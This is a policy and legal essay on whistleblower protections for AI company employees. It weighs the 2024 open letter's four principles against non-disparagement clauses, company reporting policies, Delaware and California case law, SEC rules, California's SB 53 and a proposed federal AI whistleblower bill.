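The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over "risk-related concerns", their term for worries about dangers from AI, even if no one has broken a law. It also would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Hindering includes more than cancelling shares, so a company would also break this promise if it let a critic keep her shares but excluded her from a tender offer.

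Under the second principle, companies would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Under the third, companies would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.

The fourth principle goes furthest, because under it a company would not retaliate against someone who publicly shares confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation exists, employees should use it first. Until then, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public. The signatories did not define "adequate" or say who decides whether a process has failed, and employees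 and employers will often disagree about both.

Suppose Hanna believes that her managers cut a safety test short. A company that accepted the first three principles would let her say in public that it rushes its tests. She could publish the test results only if the company also accepted the fourth, and she would first have to try the reporting channel if an adequate one existed.

### Testing the premises

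The signatories' case for ending bans on criticism runs roughly as follows:

1. Insiders have information about the risks of AI that the public lacks.
2. AI companies have financial reasons not to share it.
3. Governments do not oversee the companies well enough to make up for this.
4. Ordinary whistleblower law mainly covers illegal acts, and many of the risks are legal.
5. Contracts should therefore not stop insiders from criticising a company over these risks.

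Insiders' information advantage has grown in one important respect since 2024. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade AI companies on safety, notes that some systems have crossed thresholds the companies themselves consider too dangerous for unrestricted release. Outsiders can probe a model for weaknesses only if the company makes it public. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which relays a report by Axios. Readers could not check whether they were right. Both companies publish reports on how their models misbehave, so the public does not depend entirely on resignations and leaks, but the companies choose what goes into those reports.

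The evidence on incentives is more mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. The 2026 index records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models come close to agreed danger limits. Late in 2026, Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would have barred American states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. After the text leaked and drew heavy criticism, the company promised to rewrite part of it, according to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*.

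Yet Anthropic had also publicly supported California's SB 53, a 2025 law that imposes transparency requirements on the largest AI developers, so companies do not always follow their narrowest financial interest. The signatories claimed only that the public could not rely on all companies to share information voluntarily, and that claim has held up well.

Government oversight has changed the most. California and the European Union now have rules on incident reporting, model evaluation and risk management. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises them for staff at AI companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of its public release, citing national security. The signatories' phrase "no effective government oversight" is now too strong, since a government can order a company to suspend a model. But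 a regulator who receives a company's report on its own tests still has only the company's account, unless someone who saw the tests can contradict it. Better oversight weakens the case for going to the newspapers, because a worried employee can go to a regulator instead, but it does little to justify a ban on criticism.

Within days, Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, disputed the letter's premise about the law. Quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), he pointed out that about 45 states have "public policy exceptions", which can protect a worker who raises a concern with the authorities even if nobody has broken the law. He thought that a developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe should qualify. If he was right, the signatories underestimated their existing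 protection. However, courts developed these exceptions mainly to protect workers from dismissal, so they offer less to someone who has already left, wants to speak to a journalist and fears losing her equity. It is also uncertain which dangers qualify. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst quoted in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, suggested that protections based on public health might cover some catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover others, such as the risk that AI becomes too persuasive. California has since protected some AI whistleblowers by statute, and a bill is before Congress.

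Even if all four premises are true, they don't fully support the conclusion, because they are about missing information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism. If a company dropped the clause and kept its confidentiality agreements, the test results would stay as secret as before.

An informed person's opinion is a kind of evidence, even when readers can't see the basis for it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Readers who know what his job was can give that more weight than the same sentence from a stranger, but it should move them only so far because they can't check it. This is why the signatories needed their principle on confidential information, which is the one companies have most reason to resist.

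### May adults sell their silence?

Supporters of non-disparagement clauses can appeal to freedom of contract. Adults often give up rights for money, as when a departing employee signs a general release in return for severance. Suppose Hanna would accept as little as $50,000 to give up her right to criticise the company, and the company would pay up to $200,000 for her silence. If they settle on $120,000, she is $70,000 better off and the company $80,000. A rule against such deals would cost the two of them $150,000, and Hanna may have had nothing to say anyway. On this view, OpenAI's mistake in 2024 was that it paid nothing new for the promise and hid it until people left, and an open offer with generous severance would have been fair.

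The reply is that other people bear the risk. Suppose Hanna's criticism would have pushed the company to fix a flaw that will otherwise cost its users $10 million. The deal is still worth $150,000 to her and the company, but the users lose far more and had no say in it. Contract law does not normally let two parties agree to impose a serious harm on a third. A company also has the most reason to buy the silence of the person with the most damaging things to say, so if it can do so, the public tends to lose the most useful warnings first.

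A defender could answer that most departing employees have no $10 million warning to give, and that almost every contract affects outsiders somehow. Confidentiality agreements do affect outsiders, but the public also benefits from them, because companies would spend less on research if rivals could copy the results at once. The public benefit of banning accurate criticism is harder to see. Such a ban would make some private deals cheaper or quicker, but that benefit is small compared with a serious danger to outsiders.

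The freedom-of-contract argument is much stronger when the silence concerns a quarrel over a dismissal or an unpleasant manager, because outsiders lose little from it. The signatories' first principle covers only risk-related criticism, so a company that accepted it could still pay a departing employee not to criticize her boss.

### Secrets, security and candour

Companies worry most about the disclosure of confidential information. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures. The company cites national security as a reason, saying its technology could help a hostile state.

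This is a reason not to publish secrets, and a stronger one than it was in 2024, but it is not a reason to ban criticism that reveals no secrets. Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown security holes in widely used software. An employee who described how to get around such a model's safeguards might be giving a true and important warning, but she would also be giving criminals instructions. If she said only that the safeguards were weak, she would do less damage but persuade fewer people.

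An independent organisation could ease this conflict by checking her evidence in private, but only if companies let staff approach one. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information but did not disclose what it was, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was the kind of report the signatories had in mind.

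Managers also worry that if anyone in a meeting may later quote it to a newspaper, people will speak less openly, write less down and invite fewer colleagues. Transformer grants that executives have reason to fear a company they cannot manage. This objection is strongest against a right to disclose what colleagues said. A right only to give opinions could also make managers wary of known critics, but it would not allow employees to publish the minutes of meetings.

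The same article's author, who covered Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance for the *Guardian*, writes that almost all the whistleblowers he has worked with first raised their concerns informally, then tried an official channel, and approached the press when both had failed. Because he worked with people who did end up talking to a journalist, he would rarely meet those who were satisfied by a good internal channel or who gave up. His experience still suggests that few people go to the press on a whim.

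### Doubts about the critics

Insiders can be wrong, vain, bitter or about to join a competitor. Two of the OpenAI signatories, William Saunders and Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. That proves little about their motives in 2024, since few places do their kind of research, but a reader may reasonably take it into account. The signatories were also a small minority. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless he returned, and Platformer judged in June 2024 that most seemed content under him.

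A ban on criticism is a poor remedy for mistaken critics, because it also silences the people best placed to correct them. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) report in *Gambling with our lives* that after a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 and claimed that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", a senior colleague publicly agreed. Another colleague could have disagreed just as publicly. Mistakenly publishing a secret is harder to repair than voicing an unfair opinion, because a company can rebut the opinion but cannot make the secret confidential again.

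The term "risk-related" is not clearly defined either. The signatories' examples include deeper inequality, manipulation, misinformation and human extinction. By those examples, a complaint about a chatbot's effect on teenagers surely counts, and a complaint that the company underpays the contractors who label its data might count as a worry about inequality. Sofia Liguori's objection to Google's military work probably counts too, though some of her managers might consider it political.

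A company can easily avoid having to classify criticism by dropping the whole ban on it, as OpenAI roughly did for most former staff. Anthropic's promise not to enforce its old clauses covers only safety concerns, so someone must still decide which criticism qualifies. A company cannot do the same for secrets, because it cannot let staff publish everything. Somebody has to decide which confidential facts are about risk, and an employee who guesses wrong may lose her job.

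Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, instead complained on the day the letter appeared that the signatories offered so few specifics. He found one specific allegation in the accompanying *New York Times* article, where Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

Microsoft later reversed its denial. In an August 2024 letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan wrote that the companies had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it, and that Microsoft admitted this after a former OpenAI employee's report and press scrutiny. The group's one checkable claim therefore turned out to be substantially right.

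One confirmed claim does not prove that the signatories had many others that their agreements kept them from disclosing. Newton also complained that open letters of this kind contain little about what safe development would look like in practice. He still concluded that staff should be able to talk openly about what they see. One can accept that conclusion without believing that any particular signatory was hiding a scandal.

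The objections bear differently on the two freedoms the signatories wanted.

| Objection | Against free criticism | Against disclosing secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Adults may sell their silence | Weak if outsiders bear the risk | Stronger, since secrecy also pays for research |
| Trade secrets and security | Does not apply if the critic reveals nothing | Strong |
| Colleagues will be less candid | Slight | Strong |
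| Insiders may be wrong or biased | Moderate, since the company can reply | Strong, since nobody can undo a disclosure |
| "Risk-related" is vague | Disappears if the company drops the whole ban | Serious |
| The signatories gave few specifics | Lowers the weight of their criticism | Gives a reason to allow some disclosure |

A company could thus accept nearly every objection about secrets and still have little reason to keep a ban on criticism.

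### The companies' replies

OpenAI answered on the day of publication. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also mentioned an anonymous "integrity hotline" and the new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Google did not respond to requests for comment.

The hotline had opened in April, two months before the letter, so it was not a concession to the signatories. Its reports went to the company, whereas the signatories had also asked for a way to raise concerns with regulators and an independent organisation. Ziegler told CNN that outsiders would still find it hard to tell how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments.

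OpenAI published its internal rules for raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic published part of its rules in December 2025. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs in full. AIWI ran a campaign asking them to, and one company, which AIWI has declined to name, replied with a cease-and-desist letter.

### Freedom to criticise

The letter deserves little credit for the progress on its first principle. OpenAI dropped its clause in May 2024, and Anthropic started removing its own on 1 June, three days before the letter appeared. Google changed its terms for new hires only in late 2026, after Liguori and Andreas Kirsch spoke publicly. Meta has changed the least. Its written whistleblowing policy is reasonable in parts, but the 2026 index concludes that it is "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement".

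Reviews of written policies can miss what is in the contracts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) scored eight companies on whether they explicitly stated that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements could not prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7 each, and the other five zero. Eleven months later, Kirsch posted the lifelong clause from his Google contract, which had no exemption for protected disclosures. Google's score and Kirsch's account can both be accurate, because a company can include a reassurance in its policy but omit it from the agreement staff sign.

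What people do is better evidence than any policy. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts that Robinson criticised OpenAI's safety culture in an essay and then on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a popular podcast. Nanda signed the letter in his own name and still runs a research team at Google DeepMind. Before May 2024, somebody in Robinson's position would have had to choose between signing a lifelong ban on disparaging the company and risking his equity. But both men are prominent, and their experience may be a poor guide for a junior engineer unknown to journalists.

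### An anonymous channel

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is a step towards the channel the signatories wanted. Under the first published version (OpenAI, 2024), staff could report breaches of law, regulation or company policy. The 2026 version adds "AI Safety Concerns", which it defines as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. This is close to the signatories' idea of a risk-related concern, because it does not require anyone to have broken a rule.

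Suppose Hanna worked at OpenAI in 2026 and thought that her managers had cut a test short. The company would prefer that she discuss it with her team first. If that failed, she could write anonymously to the Integrity Line. OpenAI says it cannot see the data that would identify her, though she would have to trust that claim. The compliance team would consult experts and might pass her concern to senior executives or to the board's safety committee. The team might also close the case if it decided that the right people had already considered her concern.

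OpenAI treats this process as less than a formal investigation. Someone who reports misconduct, such as fraud, can expect an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, and OpenAI promises only that the compliance team will tell the person who raised the concern when the review has ended.

Hanna could also go straight to a government agency or to Congress without telling OpenAI. But the policy offers no route to an independent expert organisation, which the signatories had specifically requested. By their own standard, the condition in their concession is still unmet and OpenAI's staff remain free to take concerns to the public, though OpenAI would presumably disagree.

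The most detailed outside assessment is AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the 2024 version, and found that the new text at least partly addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations. It called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. It also found no appeal for employees who disagree with the outcome, no clear account of how independent the compliance team is, and no binding language that would let employees enforce the promised protection in court. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI's comments arrived. AIWI is not a neutral observer, since it campaigns for such policies and had held discussions with OpenAI, but anyone can check its main criticisms against the published text.

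Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Policies that Anthropic had not published cover other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of whether the system works, a commitment AIWI had not seen from any other leading AI company.

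The weakness is that Anthropic writes the rules that its staff can report it for breaking. In 2026 it loosened its commitment to pause development. An employee who thinks the company should have paused under the old version may now have no breach to report, even if her worry about the model hasn't changed.

In the November 2025 scores, Google's policy averaged 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI's 4.8, Anthropic's 4.7, Meta's 2.2 and xAI's 1.0. All eight companies scored zero both on monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after a case closes and on letting staff appeal to an independent body. These scores predate OpenAI's revision and Anthropic's publication. OpenAI now says it may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing some cases, which is better than no check but may be too early to catch a poor performance review the next spring.

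Arguably, the signatories also conceded too much when they agreed that staff should go through a company channel first. AIWI cites SEC figures, according to which 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95 per cent of those in its documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups, so they do not show how much riskier internal reporting is. An employer can also hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Still, the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to be wary of internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who have to protect the company. Real anonymity would address much of this worry, but it is hard to keep when only a few people saw the same test.

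### Going public with secrets

OpenAI has not adopted the signatories' principle on confidential information as a general rule. Its 2026 policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, "including media leaks", as misconduct. The policy's main text protects reports to outside authorities but has no exception for someone who goes to the press after every other route has failed.

An appendix on the European Union comes much closer to what the signatories wanted. According to the appendix, EU law may protect a person who goes to the media if she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time. The law may also protect her if she reasonably believes that the public faces imminent or manifest danger, or that involving the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. European lawmakers wrote these conditions in 2019, before the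 letter, for all kinds of industries.

Companies subject to that law therefore already operate under a limited version of the principle, which makes it harder to argue that the principle would leave an AI company unmanageable. An OpenAI engineer in Dublin who has exhausted the other channels may have legal protection if she shows a journalist the results of a safety test, but nothing in the company's policy protects a colleague in San Francisco who does the same.

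## Which of these terms the law would enforce

OpenAI withdrew its 2024 exit terms before any court ruled on them, so lawyers have to judge them by cases about other companies. Delaware law governs the equity agreement because Aestas, the holding company for staff equity, was a Delaware company. California employment law protects most of the people who signed, since OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Federal regulators also have their own rules. OpenAI could probably have made departing staff give up their legal claims, but it would have had more trouble enforcing the lifelong ban on criticism in the same document. Even so, almost no American statute was written to protect a former employee who told a newspaper about a danger that broke no law.

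### Earned equity as payment for a new promise

Under the pre-existing duty rule, a company cannot pay for a new promise with something it already owes. If OpenAI already owed Hanna her $2 million of vested units, she received nothing for promising not to criticise the company, so the promise doesn't bind her.

OpenAI would argue that it never owed her the units unconditionally, because the Aestas agreement made them depend on a general release from the start. Delaware judges have accepted similar arguments. In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, considered the case of Brad Ainslie, a former partner in the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald. The partnership agreement let the firm hold back money due to him until he signed a release "in a form and substance satisfactory" to its managing general partner. Ainslie refused because he was in a legal dispute with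 the firm's Hong Kong affiliate. The judge found that he had no answer to the agreement's plain words, and Ainslie did not appeal that part of the ruling. OpenAI's agreement used nearly the same wording, calling for a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company".

In September 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled against a man who had refused to sign a release and then claimed severance pay from his former employer, Sotera Health. His employment agreement made the release a condition of the pay. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Enforces Release as Condition Precedent to Severance Payments* (2024) stresses that the condition was explicit in the earlier agreement. An employer that doesn't ask for a release until someone leaves is in a weaker position.

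The Aestas agreement did not mention a ban on criticism, which is a different promise from a release of claims. *Cigna v. Audax* (2014), a merger dispute, favours the employee on this point. Cigna held shares in Audax, which United was buying. The merger agreement required shareholders to return a form "in form and substance reasonably acceptable to Buyer" before they could collect their money. The form contained a sweeping release of claims that the merger agreement had not mentioned. The Delaware Court of Chancery refused to enforce the release, because the shareholders were already entitled to the money and the buyer had given them nothing new in return. The judge reasoned that if the quoted phrase were enough to bind them, a buyer could add almost any obligation after the deal closed.

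Hanna could make the same argument about her promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company would reply that *Cigna* depended partly on the merger statute, and that Delaware gives drafters of limited liability company (LLC) agreements more freedom. But the judge's worry about surprise conditions applies at least as strongly to an engineer who first sees the release after she has earned her pay. Delaware contracts also carry an implied duty of good faith, which an LLC agreement cannot exclude. A judge could decide that "acceptable to the Company" let OpenAI reject a badly drafted release, but not demand another kind of promise.

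A Delaware court has ruled against an employer whose exit papers asked for more than the contract called for. According to HCAMag's *Delaware court slams Peak Utility for rewriting executive severance terms*, an executive named Robinson was entitled to a year's salary if she signed a general release in substantially the form attached to her employment contract. The company instead gave her papers that also required her to forfeit equity units, and the court found that this broke the contract. OpenAI's staff would have had a harder case to prove because, unlike Robinson, they had no agreed form to compare with their exit papers.

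If Hanna had gone to court over the ban, a judge might well have upheld her release of legal claims and struck out her promise of silence. But her agreement sent disputes to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, and courts rarely overturn a decision because the arbitrator misread the law.

Winning can also take years. Douglas Chertok owned shares in a company that OnSolve bought in 2017, and OnSolve would not pay him for them until he signed a release, among other papers. He sued in May 2020, and almost six years later Vice Chancellor Fioravanti awarded him $498,558.02 (*Douglas M. Chertok and SDTC Advisors LLC v. OnSolve, LLC*, 2026). Chertok had caused some of the delay. OnSolve had conceded, citing *Cigna*, that it could not make him sign. He received simple interest of 6.75 per cent a year, or about $293,000, but he lost his claim for a higher price and had to pay his own lawyers. A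 former employee who needed the money sooner might have signed the release instead.

### Delaware and the price of a free choice

The strongest authority on OpenAI's side comes from cases about people who left to work for competitors. Ainslie and five other former partners of Cantor Fitzgerald joined rival firms within a year of leaving. Their agreement let Cantor stop certain deferred payments if they competed within four years of leaving, and Cantor withheld between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million from each of them. The Court of Chancery called that term an unreasonable restraint, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed in January 2024.

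In *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie*, Justice Traynor (2024) reasoned that judges should normally enforce a clause that makes someone forfeit money for competing, because the person can still compete by giving up the money. Lawyers call this the employee choice doctrine. Delaware judges do check whether a non-compete clause is reasonable, since it can deprive someone of a livelihood. Traynor also rejected the argument that the forfeiture was a penalty for breaking a contract, because the partners had never met a condition for being paid. He allowed exceptions for unconscionability, bad faith and "other extraordinary circumstances".

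The partners were highly paid and had not yet received the money. Robert Rutledge was closer to an ordinary employee. He managed a plant for LKQ, a car-parts company, on a base salary of $109,000 and left for a competitor in 2021. LKQ demanded the proceeds of eight years of stock awards, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the shares had vested and he had sold them. In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, Chief Justice Seitz (2024) advised the federal appeals court hearing the case that the employee choice doctrine also applied to such awards, even when the company wanted money back. Vesting alone therefore does not protect equity under Delaware law.

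OpenAI could adapt this reasoning to speech. It would argue that Hanna may criticise the company whenever she likes and gives up only a financial benefit she accepted on those terms. The Cantor Fitzgerald agreement barred former partners from making disparaging comments to the media and made them forfeit payments for any breach, but the Supreme Court did not have to rule on the disparagement term. Aestas's legal form would also help OpenAI, because Delaware's statute on limited liability companies allows their agreements to impose penalties and forfeitures that an ordinary commercial contract could not.

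The employee choice doctrine assumes an informed choice, so it fits OpenAI's staff less well than the partners at Cantor Fitzgerald. When they joined, the partners had agreed to the forfeiture for competing, and one testified that everyone knew about it. OpenAI's staff knew at most that they would have to sign a release, and they could not have weighed a ban on criticism that nobody had shown them.

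Rutledge had to avoid competitors for nine months and the partners for up to four years, while OpenAI's clause lasted for life. Seitz left open whether judges should review a clawback "so extreme in duration and financial hardship" that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice. A lifelong ban on criticism might qualify if breaking it could lose a family most of its wealth. OpenAI would reply that its researchers are clever and could afford lawyers. A judge might agree, although an expert in machine learning doesn't necessarily understand partnership law.

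Traynor tolerated the forfeitures partly because they do not "deprive the public of the employee's services", but a forfeiture for criticism works by keeping the public from hearing what the employee would have said. Delaware judges refuse to enforce contracts that harm the public, but they demand a strong showing, and they might not extend the exception to warnings about AI.

The ruling closest to OpenAI's threat dates from August 2024 and favours the company. Young Conaway's *Delaware Corporate Law Update* (2024) summarises the case, *Seva Holdings v. Octo*, which concerned a right in a limited liability company's agreement to buy out a member's stake. The Court of Chancery held that the member had triggered this right by breaching a non-disparagement restriction through statements in lawsuits it had filed elsewhere. Statements made in litigation are usually immune from defamation claims,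 but the court held that this immunity did not block the buyout. Both parties were companies, and a buyout pays something for the stake, whereas OpenAI threatened to cancel units without payment. Still, the ruling shows that a Delaware judge will sometimes let an owner lose equity over criticism.

Losing the equity might not free Hanna to speak. After an employee named Doorly set up a rival business while still working for North American Fire, the company dismissed him and cancelled his equity units. Fox Rothschild's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Consideration for Restrictive Covenants Is Determined at Time of Execution* notes that he lost both vested and unvested units. The Court of Chancery decided that his promises to the company had lapsed, because the company had taken back the only thing it gave in return. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in February 2026, as Skadden's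 *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract* (2026) explains. The test is whether each side gave something when they made the contract, even if one side later loses what it received.

Under that rule, OpenAI could take back Hanna's units and still hold her to the release's ban on disparagement. This could happen if her promise was valid when she signed, she criticised the company a year later, and an arbitrator let it recover the units. The Supreme Court sent Doorly's case back without deciding whether his promises were reasonable, so a court could still refuse to enforce such promises on other grounds.

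Exclusion from tender offers would be the hardest of OpenAI's threats to challenge. Hanna would have to prove that the manager of Aestas used its discretion over sales in bad faith. An email threatening to exclude her unless she signed would be good evidence, but she would have much less if the company quietly left her off a list.

Other states are less willing to enforce forfeitures. In Illinois, according to the law firm Ogletree, judges must review a forfeiture for competing as they would a non-compete clause. Traynor listed California cases among those that treat the threat of losing money as a restraint. In one of them, *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the California Supreme Court held that a company could not end a retired employee's pension for going to work for a competitor. That decision protects the freedom to work and helps a critic only by analogy, but unlike Delaware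 law, it treats a financial threat as a restraint on a person's choice.

### California's rules for exit agreements

OpenAI could not avoid California law just by choosing Delaware law in its contracts. Under section 925 of California's Labor Code, an employer generally cannot require someone who lives and works mainly in the state to accept another state's law as a condition of employment. The exception applies to employees whose own lawyers negotiated that term. OpenAI could argue that the equity agreement was a contract with a separate company, or that nobody had to sign the release to keep a job, but a California judge would be reluctant to let such arguments override the state's employment law.

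The most relevant statute is section 12964.5 of the Government Code. Since 2022 it has barred employers from using an exit agreement to stop a departing employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. If the agreement has a non-disparagement clause, the employer must include a statement that she may discuss such conduct. A clause is unenforceable to the extent that it breaks these rules. The statute does not limit her to telling regulators, so she can also tell a journalist.

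If Hanna had evidence that OpenAI was defrauding customers, the company therefore could not have used its ban to silence her, although it might have argued that the fraud did not happen "in the workplace". The statute would not have helped her if she thought the company was reckless but law-abiding. The statute also allows an employer to obtain a general release of claims and to keep the amount of any severance pay secret.

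The same section requires the employer to tell a departing employee that she may consult a lawyer and to give her a reasonable time to do so, at least five business days. OpenAI's papers lapsed after seven days, which usually include only five business days, so the deadline met the minimum unless there was a public holiday that week. It is less clear that seven days was a reasonable time for Hanna, who had $2 million at stake and had to find a lawyer who understood both employment law and an unusual kind of equity. She could sign sooner, but the employer could not pressure her to do so by threatening to withdraw the offer early.

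Staff aged 40 or over had a stronger complaint, because OpenAI's deadline was shorter than the federal minimum of 21 days. That probably made their waiver of age discrimination claims invalid, but it would not automatically have cancelled their promise not to criticise the company.

California wage law might have made this arrangement unenforceable. Section 206.5 of the Labor Code forbids an employer to make a worker sign a release in order to receive wages she is already due, and any such release is void. If vested units were wages, OpenAI could not have withheld them until Hanna signed. California courts have treated bonuses and profit-sharing as wages in some cases. But in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the state's Supreme Court let a company keep a resigning employee's unvested restricted stock because he had not met the agreed conditions for earning it. OpenAI would argue that signing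 the release was another such condition, and Hanna would reply that the company itself called the units "vested". Her reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, but the question remains open.

Section 1541 of California's Civil Code allows one party to release another from an obligation in writing without receiving anything in return. OpenAI's May 2024 memo and public statement should therefore legally release former employees who had signed one-sided non-disparagement clauses. Those with mutual clauses could not rely on this release, because OpenAI had excluded their agreements.

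### The labour board and the securities regulator

American labour law protects workers who act together to improve their pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union. The National Labor Relations Board applied this protection to severance agreements in *McLaren Macomb* in February 2023. A Michigan hospital had offered severance pay to eleven workers it had permanently furloughed, in return for broad promises not to disparage it or reveal the terms. The board ruled that the hospital broke the law merely by offering the agreement, because a worker might stay quiet without ever testing whether the terms were valid.

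The board thus accepted as law what studies of non-compete clauses suggest, that people often obey terms no court would enforce. OpenAI's secrecy clause looks much like the terms the board condemned. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in September 2024, but it did not endorse the board's decision to overrule its own more permissive precedents. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, withdrew guidance that had interpreted the ruling broadly. This made prosecutions less likely but left the ruling in force, though later board members can overrule it.

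Even on its broadest reading, *McLaren Macomb* gives an AI safety researcher little protection. It doesn't cover managers or supervisors. Other workers have to bring a complaint within six months, and their criticism has to concern working conditions. Hanna could say that OpenAI exhausted its testing team with impossible deadlines. But if she said that the resulting model endangered the public, the company could argue that her criticism no longer concerned working conditions.

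Rule 21F-17 of the SEC, the securities regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. It expressly covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July 2024 that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. They alleged that the company's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that employees had to give up the rewards the SEC pays to whistleblowers.

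The release that Vox published exempted giving information to federal agencies, so the complaint would be stronger against any OpenAI agreements that lacked such an exemption. The SEC does not need to show that a company silenced anyone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality statement, without finding that KBR had used it to stop a report. Being privately held would not have exempted OpenAI from the rule, since in 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, also a private company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made staff waive whistleblower rewards.

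The complaint appears to have led to no public enforcement action against OpenAI. The SEC often investigates in private and closes cases without an announcement, so this doesn't clear the company. A fine the size of KBR's would also matter little to a company with OpenAI's revenue. The rule covers only securities law, so Hanna could use it if she thought OpenAI had misled investors about a model's safety, but not if the company had told them the truth about a dangerous product.

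### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws share this limit, because legislators wrote them to help the authorities catch lawbreakers. California's main statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects an employee who tells a government agency about conduct she reasonably believes is illegal. In early 2024, no American law required an AI company to test whether a new model could help with cyberattacks. If Hanna's managers cut such a test short, they broke no rule she could report. She could not have counted on the "public policy exceptions" in many states either.

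Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of the most powerful models from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, but the company need not have broken any law. An employee may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with power to investigate. If the company punishes her for reporting, she can sue, and if she wins, it may have to pay her legal fees.

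SB 53 also makes some otherwise lawful dangerous conduct illegal, because the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If Hanna's company had promised in its framework to run the test that her managers cut short, cutting it short would have broken the law, and she could report that violation instead. The company therefore partly controls how much protection she has, since a vague framework is harder to break.

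The statute's definitions exclude many people and many dangers. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as help in making biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time would not count. The statute protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not protect them if they go to the press. An engineer who came across test results showing a catastrophic risk while fixing a server might have no protection, and the statute does not expressly mention former employees.

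The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect more people, covering current and former staff as well as contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and House members introduced a companion bill. Those covered could tell federal authorities, Congress or their employer about breaches of federal law concerning AI, or about a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. No employment agreement could waive these rights, and no arbitration clause signed in advance could keep a dispute out of court.

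The bill would have closed the gap for anyone who reported a serious danger to the authorities, had Congress passed it before 2024. Congress had still not passed it in late 2026, and if it does not do so before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again. Like SB 53, the bill would not protect a person who goes straight to a newspaper, and it would leave companies free to ban criticism that reveals no particular danger.

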